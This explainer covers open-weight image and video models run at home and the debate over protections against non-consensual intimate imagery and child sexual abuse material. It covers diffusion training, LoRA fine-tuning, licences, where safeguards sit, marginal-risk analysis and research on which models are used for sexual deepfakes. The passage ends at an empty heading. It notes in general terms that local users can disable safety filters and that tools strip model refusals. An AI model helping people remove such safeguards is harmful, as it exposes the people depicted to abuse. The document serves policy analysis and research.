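# Open-weight image and video models run at home: the case for and against protections for ordinary people

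## Running image and video models at home

An open-weight image or video model is a generative AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone with a suitable graphics card can use one at home to make pictures or short videos from a written description (a prompt), or to change photographs they already have. No outside party sees the prompts or results of this local use. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and people can use it only through the owner's website, app or programming interface.

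Local use on a large scale began in August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights. OpenAI had launched its image generator DALL-E 2 that April but kept it on its own servers, where the company filtered prompts and finished images and could suspend accounts. Stability AI released its model with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked sexual images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) judge in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that these were no substantial barrier, because nobody could enforce the terms and anyone who had downloaded the model could turn the classifier off. Stable Diffusion's training images came from the web with little selection and included pornography and some child sexual abuse material.

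People used Stable Diffusion and its successors for art, graphics and recreation, but some used them to make sexual images of real people or of children. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms that researchers and lawmakers now use for this. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult, made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows the sexual abuse of someone under eighteen, and some laws include imagery of children who don't exist. Nudification means using software to make a clothed person in a picture appear undressed.

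People disagree about whether this harm calls for protections, and how much openness, privacy and autonomy lawful users of the same software should give up for them. Much of the disagreement depends on the technical question of which protections still work once a copy of the model is on a private computer.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion and most of its successors are diffusion models. To train one, a developer collects captioned pictures, mixes random noise into them and has a neural network estimate how to get the noise out again. One common variant, rectified flow, mixes the two along a straight line:

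mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

At t = 0 the picture is clean, and at t = 1 only noise remains. The network receives the mixture of picture and noise, the value of t and the caption. It has to predict the noise minus the picture, which is the direction in which the mixture moves as t rises. The training software measures the error, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times with other pictures and fresh noise. The German company Black Forest Labs reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it built its FLUX.2 models on this method.

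Making a new picture means travelling the line backwards. The software starts from pure noise at t = 1, gets a prediction from the network, and moves the mixture a short way in the opposite direction:

new mixture = old mixture − step × prediction

After fifty steps of 1/50 each, t has reached 0 and the noise has become a picture. The prompt steers every step. A second network, the text encoder, turns the words into numbers, which the image network takes in along with the mixture. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Most models do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Video models remove the noise from all of a clip's frames together, which helps keep a face or a room consistent between frames.

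The network's parameters, also called its weights, are a file of numbers once training ends. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a radio report on open-weight models, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. FLUX 3 Image Klein, an image model from October 2026, has 5.6 billion of them. They take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or 5.6 gigabytes at one byte with some loss of precision, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). The file is not an archive of the training pictures, although a model can memorise a few. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment on 350,000 of the most duplicated training examples that found 109 near copies.

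Anyone with the model file and a program to run it can quickly generate pictures offline. Black Forest Labs also released a "distilled" version of FLUX 3 Image Klein, which was trained further to work in fewer steps. In a test with 16 steps, it generated a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds on an RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card.

### Editing, animation and add-ons

Image editing works the same way, with a photograph as an extra input. In inpainting, the user marks a region and the model redraws it from noise, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Newer models also accept a written instruction with the photograph, such as to change a person's jacket. Black Forest Labs built FLUX 3 Image Klein to combine up to ten reference images and to confine an edit to a box that the user draws. *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (movetheneedle.news, 2026) points out that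 a request for a different jacket can also alter the face or background.

Image-to-video starts from a still picture and generates the motion. MiniMax H3, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, can do this or generate video from text alone. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026) explains that a user can supply one picture as the first or last frame, or two pictures and have the model fill in what happens between them. A second version of H3 takes reference images, video clips and sound recordings, up to twelve files in total. Pika H3 Flex, which Pika Labs released on 29 October 2026, also takes up to twelve references and needs only six sampling steps to produce video with stereo sound, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026).

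Users can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can teach it a drawing style, a product or a face that the original training never covered. According to Kamachee and colleagues, DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, could do this with three to five reference pictures. They regard it as a turning point for abuse because an ordinary person's social media photographs were now enough, whereas earlier misuse had mostly involved celebrities.

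Most fine-tuning at home now produces a LoRA, short for low-rank adapter. The weights of a model sit mostly in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. A LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training has to find about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% as many as W holds. The product of B and A is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, so adding it to W can change every entry, though only in the limited patterns that rank 16 allows.

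The saving explains why LoRAs spread so widely. Mai and colleagues note that people can train them from a few images on consumer hardware and share them separately from the base model. LoRAs have many legitimate uses, and developers encourage them. Black Forest Labs, for example, had LoRA training ready for FLUX 3 Image Klein on the day of release. But a LoRA can also specialise a general-purpose model in producing NCII or CSAM.

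### Tools and services

Mai and colleagues distinguish a tool, which the user runs and configures directly, from a service, which a third party manages and the user reaches through an app or website. This differs from the distinction between open-weight and closed models, because a service can run either kind. The same model can also be available both ways. Black Forest Labs, for example, gives away the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein and also sells access to it on its own servers, from $0.009 an image.

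Kamachee and colleagues describe how open-weight models usually reach users. A developer publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Other people download it, fine-tune it and upload their versions, and some operators build apps and websites on those versions, including nudification apps. Someone who has never installed a model may therefore be using an open-weight one without knowing it.

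The operator of a hosted service can read prompts, block outputs and close accounts if it wants to. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer see how people use it or intervene. Mai and colleagues describe the indirect evidence that remains, such as download counts, the example images that uploaders post and whatever later appears on the public web.

### What people run in late 2026

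Graphics memory is the main limit at home, because a model's weights have to fit, or nearly fit, into it. Two techniques help larger models run. Quantisation stores each number with fewer digits, and offloading keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which makes it run more slowly. The figures below for the two FLUX models come from their developer, Black Forest Labs, in its release announcement and *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*. Those for Qwen-Image-2.1 are estimates from Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a guide to running that model locally. The Z-Image figures come from invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026), and the LTX-2.5 figure comes from the trade magazine Open Source For You. For MiniMax H3, the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud repeats a claim by ComfyUI, a program for running such models.

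| Model | Developer | Output | Parameters | Graphics memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | images, edits | 5.6 billion | 8 GB |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B Base | Black Forest Labs | images, edits | 4 billion | about 13 GB |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | images, edits | 7 billion | 11 GB, or 6 GB with offloading |
| Z-Image | Alibaba | images | 6 billion | 16 GB |
| LTX-2.5 | Lightricks | video with sound | not given | from 16 GB |
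| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | video with sound | 33 billion | 12 GB with offloading |

These are the specifications of gaming computers. Generating video takes longer and needs more disk space than generating still images (the smallest working set of files for MiniMax H3 is 42.5 GB), but it no longer requires a data centre.

People keep using older models alongside new ones. Wan 2.2, a video model that Alibaba released in July 2025, was still the newest Wan flagship with open weights when Atlas Cloud checked on 20 August 2026. Alibaba had kept the next four flagships, up to Wan 3.0, closed, but this does not affect the copies of Wan 2.2 that people already have.

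### What the licences ask

Some developers require users to filter content. In its June 2026 licence for Krea 2, an image model with 12.9 billion parameters, Krea (2026) requires "reasonable and appropriate" measures to detect and prevent prohibited or unlawful content in any deployment. It suggests free classifiers, commercial moderation services or human review. Users may not remove security, provenance or watermarking mechanisms. A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then destroy every copy.

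Black Forest Labs licenses its most capable open-weight models on stricter terms than its smallest ones. It states in *Capable, Open, and Safe* that the licences for the most capable models require filters, and its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* put the same duty on businesses that run its FLUX [dev] models themselves. The larger FLUX.2 models are free for private users under the *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*. But the company released the two smallest FLUX.2 models, which are among the easiest to run at home, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no conditions on what the user makes. On the card for one of them, the company lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the uses it rules out, but also says that nothing on the card restricts the licence.

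Other developers say less about filters. Under the LTX-2 licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, Lightricks permits any purpose outside a list of restricted uses and charges companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more. Its documentation for LTX-2.5 mentions a "more filtered" training dataset but doesn't specify what the company filtered out. Lightricks also published a version of LTX-2.5 from before the final stages of training, for people who want to train it further themselves, and warned that fine-tuned versions may bring new safety risks. This version lacks any protection that the final stages may have added. Alibaba released Wan 2.2 under Apache 2.0, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* found no explicit description of its training data. Alibaba moved to a research licence with separate commercial terms for Qwen-Image-2.1, gen-ai.news reported in September 2026.

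MiniMax was stricter and excluded some countries from the H3 licence. According to a notice on Hugging Face in MiniMax's name, it did this because others can deploy and modify open weights independently, which makes compliance difficult where regulation is unsettled. People in those countries may apply for a licence if they commit to guardrails that meet local law.

Black Forest Labs calls its licences enforceable, while Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models effectively unenforceable. Licences can probably be enforced against companies that sell a service in public, since they can be identified and contacted, and Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to businesses that misuse its models. Enforcement probably doesn't work against private people who run the same models at home, because nobody learns what they do with them.

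A safety filter that ships as separate code checks the prompt before the model runs or the picture afterwards. The model works without the filter, so a local user can remove it, whatever the licence requires.

### Where a protection can sit

There are eight places to put a protection, and downloading the model affects them differently.

- Training data: a developer can leave sexual or abusive pictures out of the training set. Black Forest Labs filters out several categories of nudity and pornography, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit, to exclude known CSAM. The resulting gap is part of the weights, so it survives a download. A user can try to fill it by fine-tuning on other pictures.
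- Weights: after the main training, a developer can train the model further to suppress certain content, or to leave an invisible watermark in its pictures. Both survive a download until someone alters the weights. Black Forest Labs expects its own suppression to be hard to undo, but its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. On watermarks, Mai and colleagues find the research mixed as to whether fine-tuning removes them.
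- Safety filter: it survives only if the user keeps it running. On a hosted service the operator makes that choice.
- Model-sharing site: the site can screen uploads, ask downloaders for their details and take models down. All of this stops at the download. Models that a site removes can move to file-sharing sites and private forums, and Black Forest Labs concedes that no one can fully withdraw a released model.
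- Application: the program in which someone runs a model can have checks of its own. They do not travel with the weights, and the user can open the same file in another program.
- Device: a phone or an operating system could check pictures on the machine itself, whichever model made them. Downloading a model leaves such a check in place, so the question becomes whether the owner of the device can switch it off.
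- The depicted person's own photographs: people can limit who sees their pictures, or alter them slightly before posting in order to spoil later edits. This does not depend on the model's developer or on the user's goodwill. It cannot reach photographs that are already in other people's hands.
- Law: it binds the person and so survives every download, but the authorities need evidence of what someone did in private. It also varies by place. England and Wales criminalise making NCII of an adult, while federal law in the United States covers only its distribution.

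## The arguments for and against protections

Both sides accept that nobody can recall a released model or see what its users do at home. Supporters of protections take this as a reason to build in safeguards before release, while opponents take it as a reason to expect most safeguards to fail. Both sides also combine factual claims with moral claims that evidence can't confirm or undermine.

### The case for protections

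The argument has five premises:

1. The people in the pictures never agreed to the risk, and they can do little to avoid it. (Moral, though how much they can do is an empirical matter.)
2. Nobody can recall a model after its release. (Empirical.)
3. Nobody can monitor local use. (Empirical.)
4. Developers can foresee that some people will use a capable image or video model to make NCII and CSAM. (Empirical.)
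5. Some protections would prevent enough of this harm to justify their cost to lawful users. (Empirical as to how much they prevent, moral as to how much is enough.)

Conclusion: developers, model-sharing sites and perhaps the makers of devices should adopt those protections.

The first four premises could all be true even if every available protection were useless, so the last one carries much of the weight.

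The Associated Press' *Minnesota Considers Blocking 'Nudify' Apps That Use AI To Make Explicit Images* describes how Molly Kelley discovered that someone she knew had used nudification software, without her consent, to turn family photographs from social media into explicit images and videos of her. The same person had targeted about 80 to 85 other women, most of them in Minnesota. These women were at risk even if they had never used an image model or heard of one.

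Few people dispute that developers can't recall released models or monitor how people use them at home. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that a developer can't ensure that every existing copy receives a safety update. Developers do sometimes learn about local use, however. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed eleven members of a project that makes open-source face-swapping software. One of its leaders sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, but tried not to look at that part because he wanted the reports for fixing bugs.

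Kamachee and colleagues argue that the misuse of Stable Diffusion in 2022 gave later developers of video models enough warning to foresee similar misuse. Of the ten popular families of open-weight video models they examined, five had licences that prohibited NCII, so at least those developers had thought of it. None of the ten developers reported testing what their models could do after being fine-tuned on sexual material. Still, it is easier to foresee that some misuse will happen than to foresee how much, and the makers of ordinary photo editors could have foreseen some too. Foreseeing misuse also creates a duty to act only if developers can do something useful about it.

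Other supporters of protections object to how developers decide on a release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out that developers alone make this decision, with no shared standard to guide them. They call each new open-weight model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They worry mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but their point about the public's lack of consent also applies to imagery. They also value openness, which gives startups, teachers and independent researchers access to tools that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and they fear that one serious incident could turn the public against it.

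### The case against protections

The opposing argument also has five premises:

1. The capability that produces abusive pictures also produces lawful erotica, art, satire and research material. (Empirical.)
2. What adults make at home for themselves is their own business. (Moral.)
3. Open models spread power more widely and let outsiders examine how the models work. (Empirical, though people differ on how much this is worth.)
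4. Barriers that users can remove burden honest people and miss determined abusers. (Empirical.)
5. Blame belongs to the person who misuses a tool and not to its maker. (Moral.)

Conclusion: governments and companies should leave general-purpose models and private computers alone, and the law should pursue the people who commit abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues favour protections, but they write that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual images as to make NCII. A developer therefore can't easily remove one ability and leave the other. One leader of the face-swapping project told Widder and colleagues that he had no objection to pornography, but he backed a complete ban on helping users make it. A user's picture might show his wife, who had agreed, or a neighbour's twelve-year-old daughter, and the leader didn't want the job of finding out which. A safety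 filter has even less information, because consent is not visible in a picture. It can block all nudity, which stops lawful work, or allow nudity when the people look like adults, which lets NCII through.

Free-expression groups treat image generators as a new medium for speech. In *Censoring the technologies of free expression*, FIRE, a US civil-liberties organisation, says four people have a speech interest in a generated image: the programmer, the person who writes the prompt, anyone who shares the image and anyone who wants to see it. FIRE compares the software to Photoshop, which people could already use to make a defamatory picture, and argues that only the effort required has changed. In later comments on proposed AI laws, FIRE (2026) adds that liability belongs to the wrongdoer, whatever tool they used.

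Advocates of unrestricted software also appeal to ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," wrote Eric Hartford, who publishes language models with their refusals removed, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. He compared his computer to a toaster, a car and a lighter. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, holds that users must have "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he objects to licences that forbid particular uses. He argues that a state that practises torture will ignore a licence against it, since enforcement depends on that state's courts, and that if every programmer banned the uses they disliked, nobody could rely on a system made of hundreds of programs. He also thinks such terms are wrong in themselves, just as it would be wrong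 to sell pens with conditions on what people may write.

People who make sexual material argue from privacy. A user of OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Censorship makes writing an adult novel with ChatGPT impossible*, drafted a charter under which an AI system would fulfil any lawful request for private use. The user argued that a private exchange with a machine is not publication, so the standards for public posts shouldn't apply to it. The charter is one person's view and came from a dispute about text, but its reasoning fits local image models even better, because no company is involved in the exchange.

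The argument about power concerns who decides what a model may produce. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that strips refusals from open-weight language models, told NPR (in a report republished by WYSU) that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he said, that will lock existing power structures in place. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the developers of closed models alone set the limits of acceptable behaviour. Open weights let other people set different limits. They also let researchers do work that a filter would prevent, such as simulating how people behave online when some are abusive.

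Open weights help outsiders scrutinize a model, but only in part. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can't tell from the weights alone what data a developer used. Anyone can inspect the weights of Alibaba's Wan video models, for example, but when Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba how it had filtered sexual material out of the training data, they received no reply.

Members of the face-swapping project told Widder and colleagues why they thought barriers would fail. They had considered a watermark and a pornography filter, but anyone who could read the source code could remove them. Some also thought that forcing restrictions on users would mean invading their computers. One leader expected a filter to make matters worse because someone would copy the code without it and users would move to the copy, leaving a community whose moderators banned people for asking how to make pornography.

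Some opponents of particular laws share the aim of protecting victims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls this a legitimate goal but warns that a new property right in people's "replicas" would suppress satire and other lawful speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar objection to a US bill that would hold toolmakers liable for unauthorised replicas. Its example is software that animates old photographs without approval from everyone in them. Cato expects open-source projects and small companies to suffer most, because they can least afford lawyers and compliance staff.

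### Protecting users, children and people in photographs

The strength of these arguments depends on whom a protection is meant to help. It may aim to protect adult users from their own choices, or it may aim to protect children who use the software or third parties such as the people in photographs.

The autonomy argument is strong against measures meant to protect adults from themselves. If someone generates pictures of fictional adults at home and shows them to nobody, nobody else's consent is needed. Stallman's comparison with the pen applies fully here, even if a company or government thinks the habit unhealthy or the pictures degrading. The loss of privacy is also hard to justify, because checking the pictures would mean inspecting private sexual material to prevent a harm that, if it occurs at all, falls on the person who chose to make them.

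Children who use the software have less claim than adults to decide for themselves, and most people accept that parents may limit what they see. The usual objection is that measures to protect children also affect adults. In a dispute about chatbots, EFF argued that a US bill to protect minors would burden everyone's right to speak, read and interact online, and would lead smaller developers to shut young people out altogether. A setting that a parent turns on for a child's account avoids part of this problem, since other adults don't have to prove their age. It might also protect other children, since Kamachee and colleagues report that many of the people who make NCII are minors with little technical skill.

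Autonomy is a much weaker objection to protecting third parties, because they have autonomy and privacy too. A man who makes a nude image from a colleague's photograph is making a decision about her body and image without involving her. Stallman doesn't claim a right to do this, and he accepts that criminal law applies to whatever people do with free software. He also writes that programmers needn't build features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. On that view, a developer could leave pornography out of the training data without violating freedom 0, but a licence that forbids particular uses would violate it.

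One of the face-swappers, who rejected this reasoning in part, told Widder and colleagues that making pornography of someone without consent was acceptable as long as it hurt nobody, and that the harm came from posting it where others, including the person shown, might find it. If he is right, protections should concentrate on sharing and leave local use alone. But the person shown bears the risk that the file will leak or that its maker will later decide to share it, and only the maker controls that risk. Some people also use altered images for extortion, which requires only a threat to publish. Many people would add a moral claim that surveys of harm can't settle, which is that using someone as sexual material against her will wrongs her even if she never learns of it.

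Sexual images of children who don't exist depict no real person, so the case against them has to rest on two other premises, both of them empirical. The images can make it harder for investigators to tell which children need rescue, and the model that produced them may have learned from pictures of real victims.

The distinction also matters for the choice of protection. A filter that blocks all nudity to stop someone from making fake nudes of a colleague also restricts people who draw fictional adults. A device that scans every picture invades the privacy of both. If the colleague alters her own photographs before posting them, to make them harder to manipulate, she doesn't restrict anyone else's software. The autonomy argument therefore hardly applies to this measure, and the main question is whether it works.

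### How much risk open-weight models add

FIRE's comparison with Photoshop raises the question of how much harm open-weight models add beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older tools. This added harm is called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk, and notes that it can be negative, since a release may also reduce a risk.

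Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. They applied the steps to non-consensual intimate imagery themselves, and for child sexual abuse material they reviewed a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For NCII, these are individuals or online groups who alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures. For CSAM, they are hobbyist groups and forums that share abuse material.
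2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models. People had long made sexual composites in Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older methods. For CSAM, Thiel and colleagues found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they studied.
3. List the existing defences. Social media companies can remove NCII, and the nonprofit StopNCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. For CSAM there are criminal laws and shared lists of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known images. A newly generated picture is on no such list.
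4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a chosen person, and once someone has shared the result, people without Photoshop skills can use it. For CSAM, Thiel and colleagues traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion models. They warned that offenders could create new images of past victims, that people caught with real abuse images could pass them off as synthetic, and that moderators and police would have more to sort through.
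5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, many of which already ran on a laptop or phone. They thought it both feasible and justified to act against models specialised for NCII and against the distribution of the images. The options for CSAM included cleaning the training data and making watermarks harder to remove.
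6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Future models may have robust safeguards, but people will go on misusing the old ones. On the CSAM side, better models could increase the risk, and the legal status of synthetic images was uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII and that plausible defences seemed difficult. They reached no such conclusion of their own about CSAM, but of the seven misuse studies they reviewed, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, only the one on CSAM covered all six steps. That study's "before" figure has a weakness. Stable Diffusion had been in circulation since 2022, so the 2023 forum data didn't measure conditions before its release.

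Supporters of openness sometimes cite the paper for the opposite conclusion. Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, written by one of the paper's co-authors, names Stable Diffusion XL and reports "insufficient evidence" to characterise the marginal risk of such models. That fairly summarises the paper's findings across all seven kinds of misuse, but not its findings on NCII. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) also identifies NCII and CSAM as better documented than the other harms. It warns that a licensing scheme for models that need enormous computing power to train would miss the image models behind these harms, which need far less.

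How much risk an open-weight model adds also depends on the closed model it is compared with. An unfiltered open-weight model adds a great deal of risk compared with DALL-E 2. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to produce NCII of chosen individuals on a large scale. The added risk is much smaller compared with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which users employed to make sexualised images in late December 2025 and January 2026, at a peak rate of thousands an hour. According to Lawfare, experts had expected such images to come mainly from open-source models and to circulate in encrypted or underground chats. However, xAI could still change what Grok allowed, which a developer can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

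If analysts compare each new release with everything already available, including earlier open-weight models, a model slightly better than the last one adds only a slight risk. Ten such releases in a row could each pass the test and together make abuse far easier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related criticism that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because people keep fine-tuning the model afterwards. Most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against a baseline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk over closed models as an open question.

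Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of openness, and it covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of.

### Whether it is too late

Many opponents of protections argue that they come too late. "This genie's out of the bottle," one contributor to a face-swapping project told Widder and colleagues. Others said that if their project closed, users would switch to a competitor. They also said that deleting the code would only spread it further, as happened when GitHub, which hosted their code, removed a program popular with music pirates and copies appeared everywhere.

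Nobody can withdraw the existing models, but safeguards on the next one may still be useful. Their value depends on how far the new model surpasses the old ones, since a person who wants longer or more realistic video may find a 2022 image model a poor substitute. The old models' availability is hardly a reason to reject protections outside the model, such as a check on a device or a social media company's removal of an image. The NTIA, a US government agency, notes that part of the risk from harmful content depends on how well platforms and other distributors can stop it from spreading.

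Kamachee and colleagues answer what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument with the principle of harm reduction, which values a measure for the harm it prevents even if some harm continues. They expect extra effort to deter people who act on impulse or have little skill. They also argue that early choices shape what comes later. LAION-5B, a large collection of web images with captions, was released in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still commonly use models trained on the original. The example supports taking care before a release, but it also supports the opponents' point that corrections afterwards achieve little.

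Supporters of protections draw their main evidence that obstacles help from online piracy. Pirated films and music remain available to anyone who searches hard enough. Even so, Smith (2023) concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Danaher and colleagues (2017) found that people shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. These results suggest that a barrier can matter without stopping everyone.

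The comparison with film piracy is imperfect. A film pirate can buy the same film legally, but a nude picture that its subject refuses to allow has no legal version. Someone blocked from making such a picture may give up or look for another tool, and film sales figures can't show which is more common. Removing search results also makes a file harder to find, while a filter on a home computer acts on a file the user already has.

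One of the face-swappers agreed with much of the harm-reduction argument. He told Widder and colleagues that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly don't care how the software works and just want the result, so restrictions in the code would "stop a lot of people already", although very good programmers would remove them. His colleagues had opposed such restrictions because they wouldn't stop everyone.

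### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that 100 people would use a model to make NCII. Seventy are casual and will give up if it takes much effort, and the other 30 are determined. A barrier stops 60% of the casual makers and none of the determined ones:

makers stopped = 70 × 0.6 = 42

makers left = 100 − 42 = 58

But some of the 42 may go elsewhere. If half of them turn to a hosted service that will do what they want, 21 return to the total:

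makers left = 58 + 21 = 79

The barrier has cut the number of makers by 21%, half of what it seemed to achieve at first. More generally, if c is the casual share, s the share of them that the barrier stops, and d the share of those stopped who go elsewhere, the fraction of makers left is

1 − c × s × (1 − d)

With the numbers above, this is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. By this measure, protections are pointless only if there are no casual makers, the barrier stops none of them, or everyone it stops finds another tool. All three quantities are empirical. The 21 people who moved are also now using a service whose operator can see and refuse their requests.

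Counting makers can overstate the benefit to victims. Suppose each casual maker targets one person and each determined maker targets ten. Without the barrier, the 70 casual and 30 determined makers have 370 victims. With it, they have 349, assuming that the 21 who moved carry on as before. The number of makers falls by 21%, but the number of victims falls by less than 6%. A single maker can target many people; one targeted Molly Kelley and more than 80 other women.

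The calculation should also include lawful users. If 10,000 of them have the same software and the barrier wrongly stops 1% from making something they wanted, it obstructs 100 innocent people to stop 21 abusers. Many would accept that trade, since being unable to make a picture is a much smaller harm than being the subject of an abusive one. At an error rate of 10%, the barrier would obstruct 1,000 innocent people.

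## Which models are used for sexual deepfakes

Local use leaves no public record, so researchers study which models people use for sexual deepfakes by counting publicly visible models and add-ons on model-sharing sites, paid requests, and finished pictures and videos. These counts are good evidence that most sexual material comes from a few model families, but much weaker evidence of how much of it shows real people.

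### Video models on Reddit and Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models in late 2025. They chose the families by searching Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for ways to count mentions of each family, but most offered no counts. They used six large Reddit forums (three for AI art and video in general, three for sexual material), Civitai, and an archive of models from Civitai. In each place, they searched for the families by name and calculated each family's share of the results.

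| Model family | Reddit, general | Reddit, sexual | Models on Civitai and archive, general | Models on Civitai and archive, sexual | Videos on Civitai, general | Videos on Civitai, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% | 91% | 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% | no data | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% | 6% | 24% | 16% | 3% | 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | under 1% | 3% | 6% | 6% | 1% |
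| Other six families | 41% | 8% | 24% | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Wan 2.x, from Alibaba, accounted for about 40% of the hits in the sexual forums and 16% in the general ones. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, had an even larger share in the sexual forums, and the two families together accounted for 86% of the hits there.

The ratio of a family's sexual share to its general share is a rough measure of over-representation. For Wan, it is 2.5 on Reddit but only 1.04 among videos on Civitai, because people there used Wan for nearly all videos, sexual or not. Kamachee and colleagues name four families as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 in all three comparisons. Stable Video Diffusion exceeds 1 only on Reddit, LTX-Video only among models, and HunyuanVideo only among videos.

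Search hits are also a crude measure. A post asking for help with Wan counts as much as one containing a finished video, and short search terms such as "Wan" and "Cosmos" can match unrelated text. On Civitai, the researchers found sexual videos by searching for three keywords, but found the others with an empty search and the site's filter switched on, so the last two columns aren't strictly comparable. A footnote in the paper gives lower Reddit ratios for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion, 1.39 and 1.04, without explaining the difference. Errors of this kind wouldn't erase Wan's lead on Civitai, but they might erase the smaller differences between model families.

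The comparison leaves out sexual video made with closed models or with image models combined with animation tools. Kamachee and colleagues say such combinations produce a substantial fraction of AI video online. When they ran the same Reddit searches for Grok Imagine, xAI's closed video generator, in November 2025, it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual hits. This was before the wave of sexualised images that users made with Grok that winter.

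### From sexual videos to non-consensual ones

Kamachee and colleagues assumed that the models people use most for sexual content are also the ones they use most for NCII. They didn't search for NCII directly because that is legally and ethically risky.

This works if people depict real victims about equally often with each model. Suppose model A produced 60 of 100 sexual videos and model B produced 40. If 10% of each model's videos are non-consensual, A accounts for six and B for four, the same 60:40 split. But if the rates are 5% for A and 15% for B, A accounts for three and B for six, so the less popular model produced two-thirds of the non-consensual videos.

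The rates might differ partly because some models mostly draw cartoon characters, and a sexual cartoon usually has no real victim. Kamachee and colleagues considered this, but judged from the videos they saw that none of the ten families leaned towards cartoons.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, looked at non-consensual material more directly. They collected 3,661 threads posted between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on an anonymous image forum's adult request board, where people upload photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. They used one classifier to discard pictures that weren't sexual, a commercial detector to pick out the AI-generated ones, and a third program to look for real photographs in which someone had altered only the clothing, which left 15,902 images. They also included all 8,203 videos, after finding that more than 98% of the 200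 they checked were AI-generated sexual content.

The commercial detector also estimates which model made a file. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. These results support the assumption for Wan, the leading family in both studies, but don't confirm the Reddit ranking, which put Stable Video Diffusion first.

Cui and colleagues' figures come from one forum over 41 days and depend on a detector that may misidentify models that users have altered heavily. The researchers also could not verify whether the people in the pictures had consented, although consent is unlikely when people give strangers a photograph of someone they know.

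### Image models

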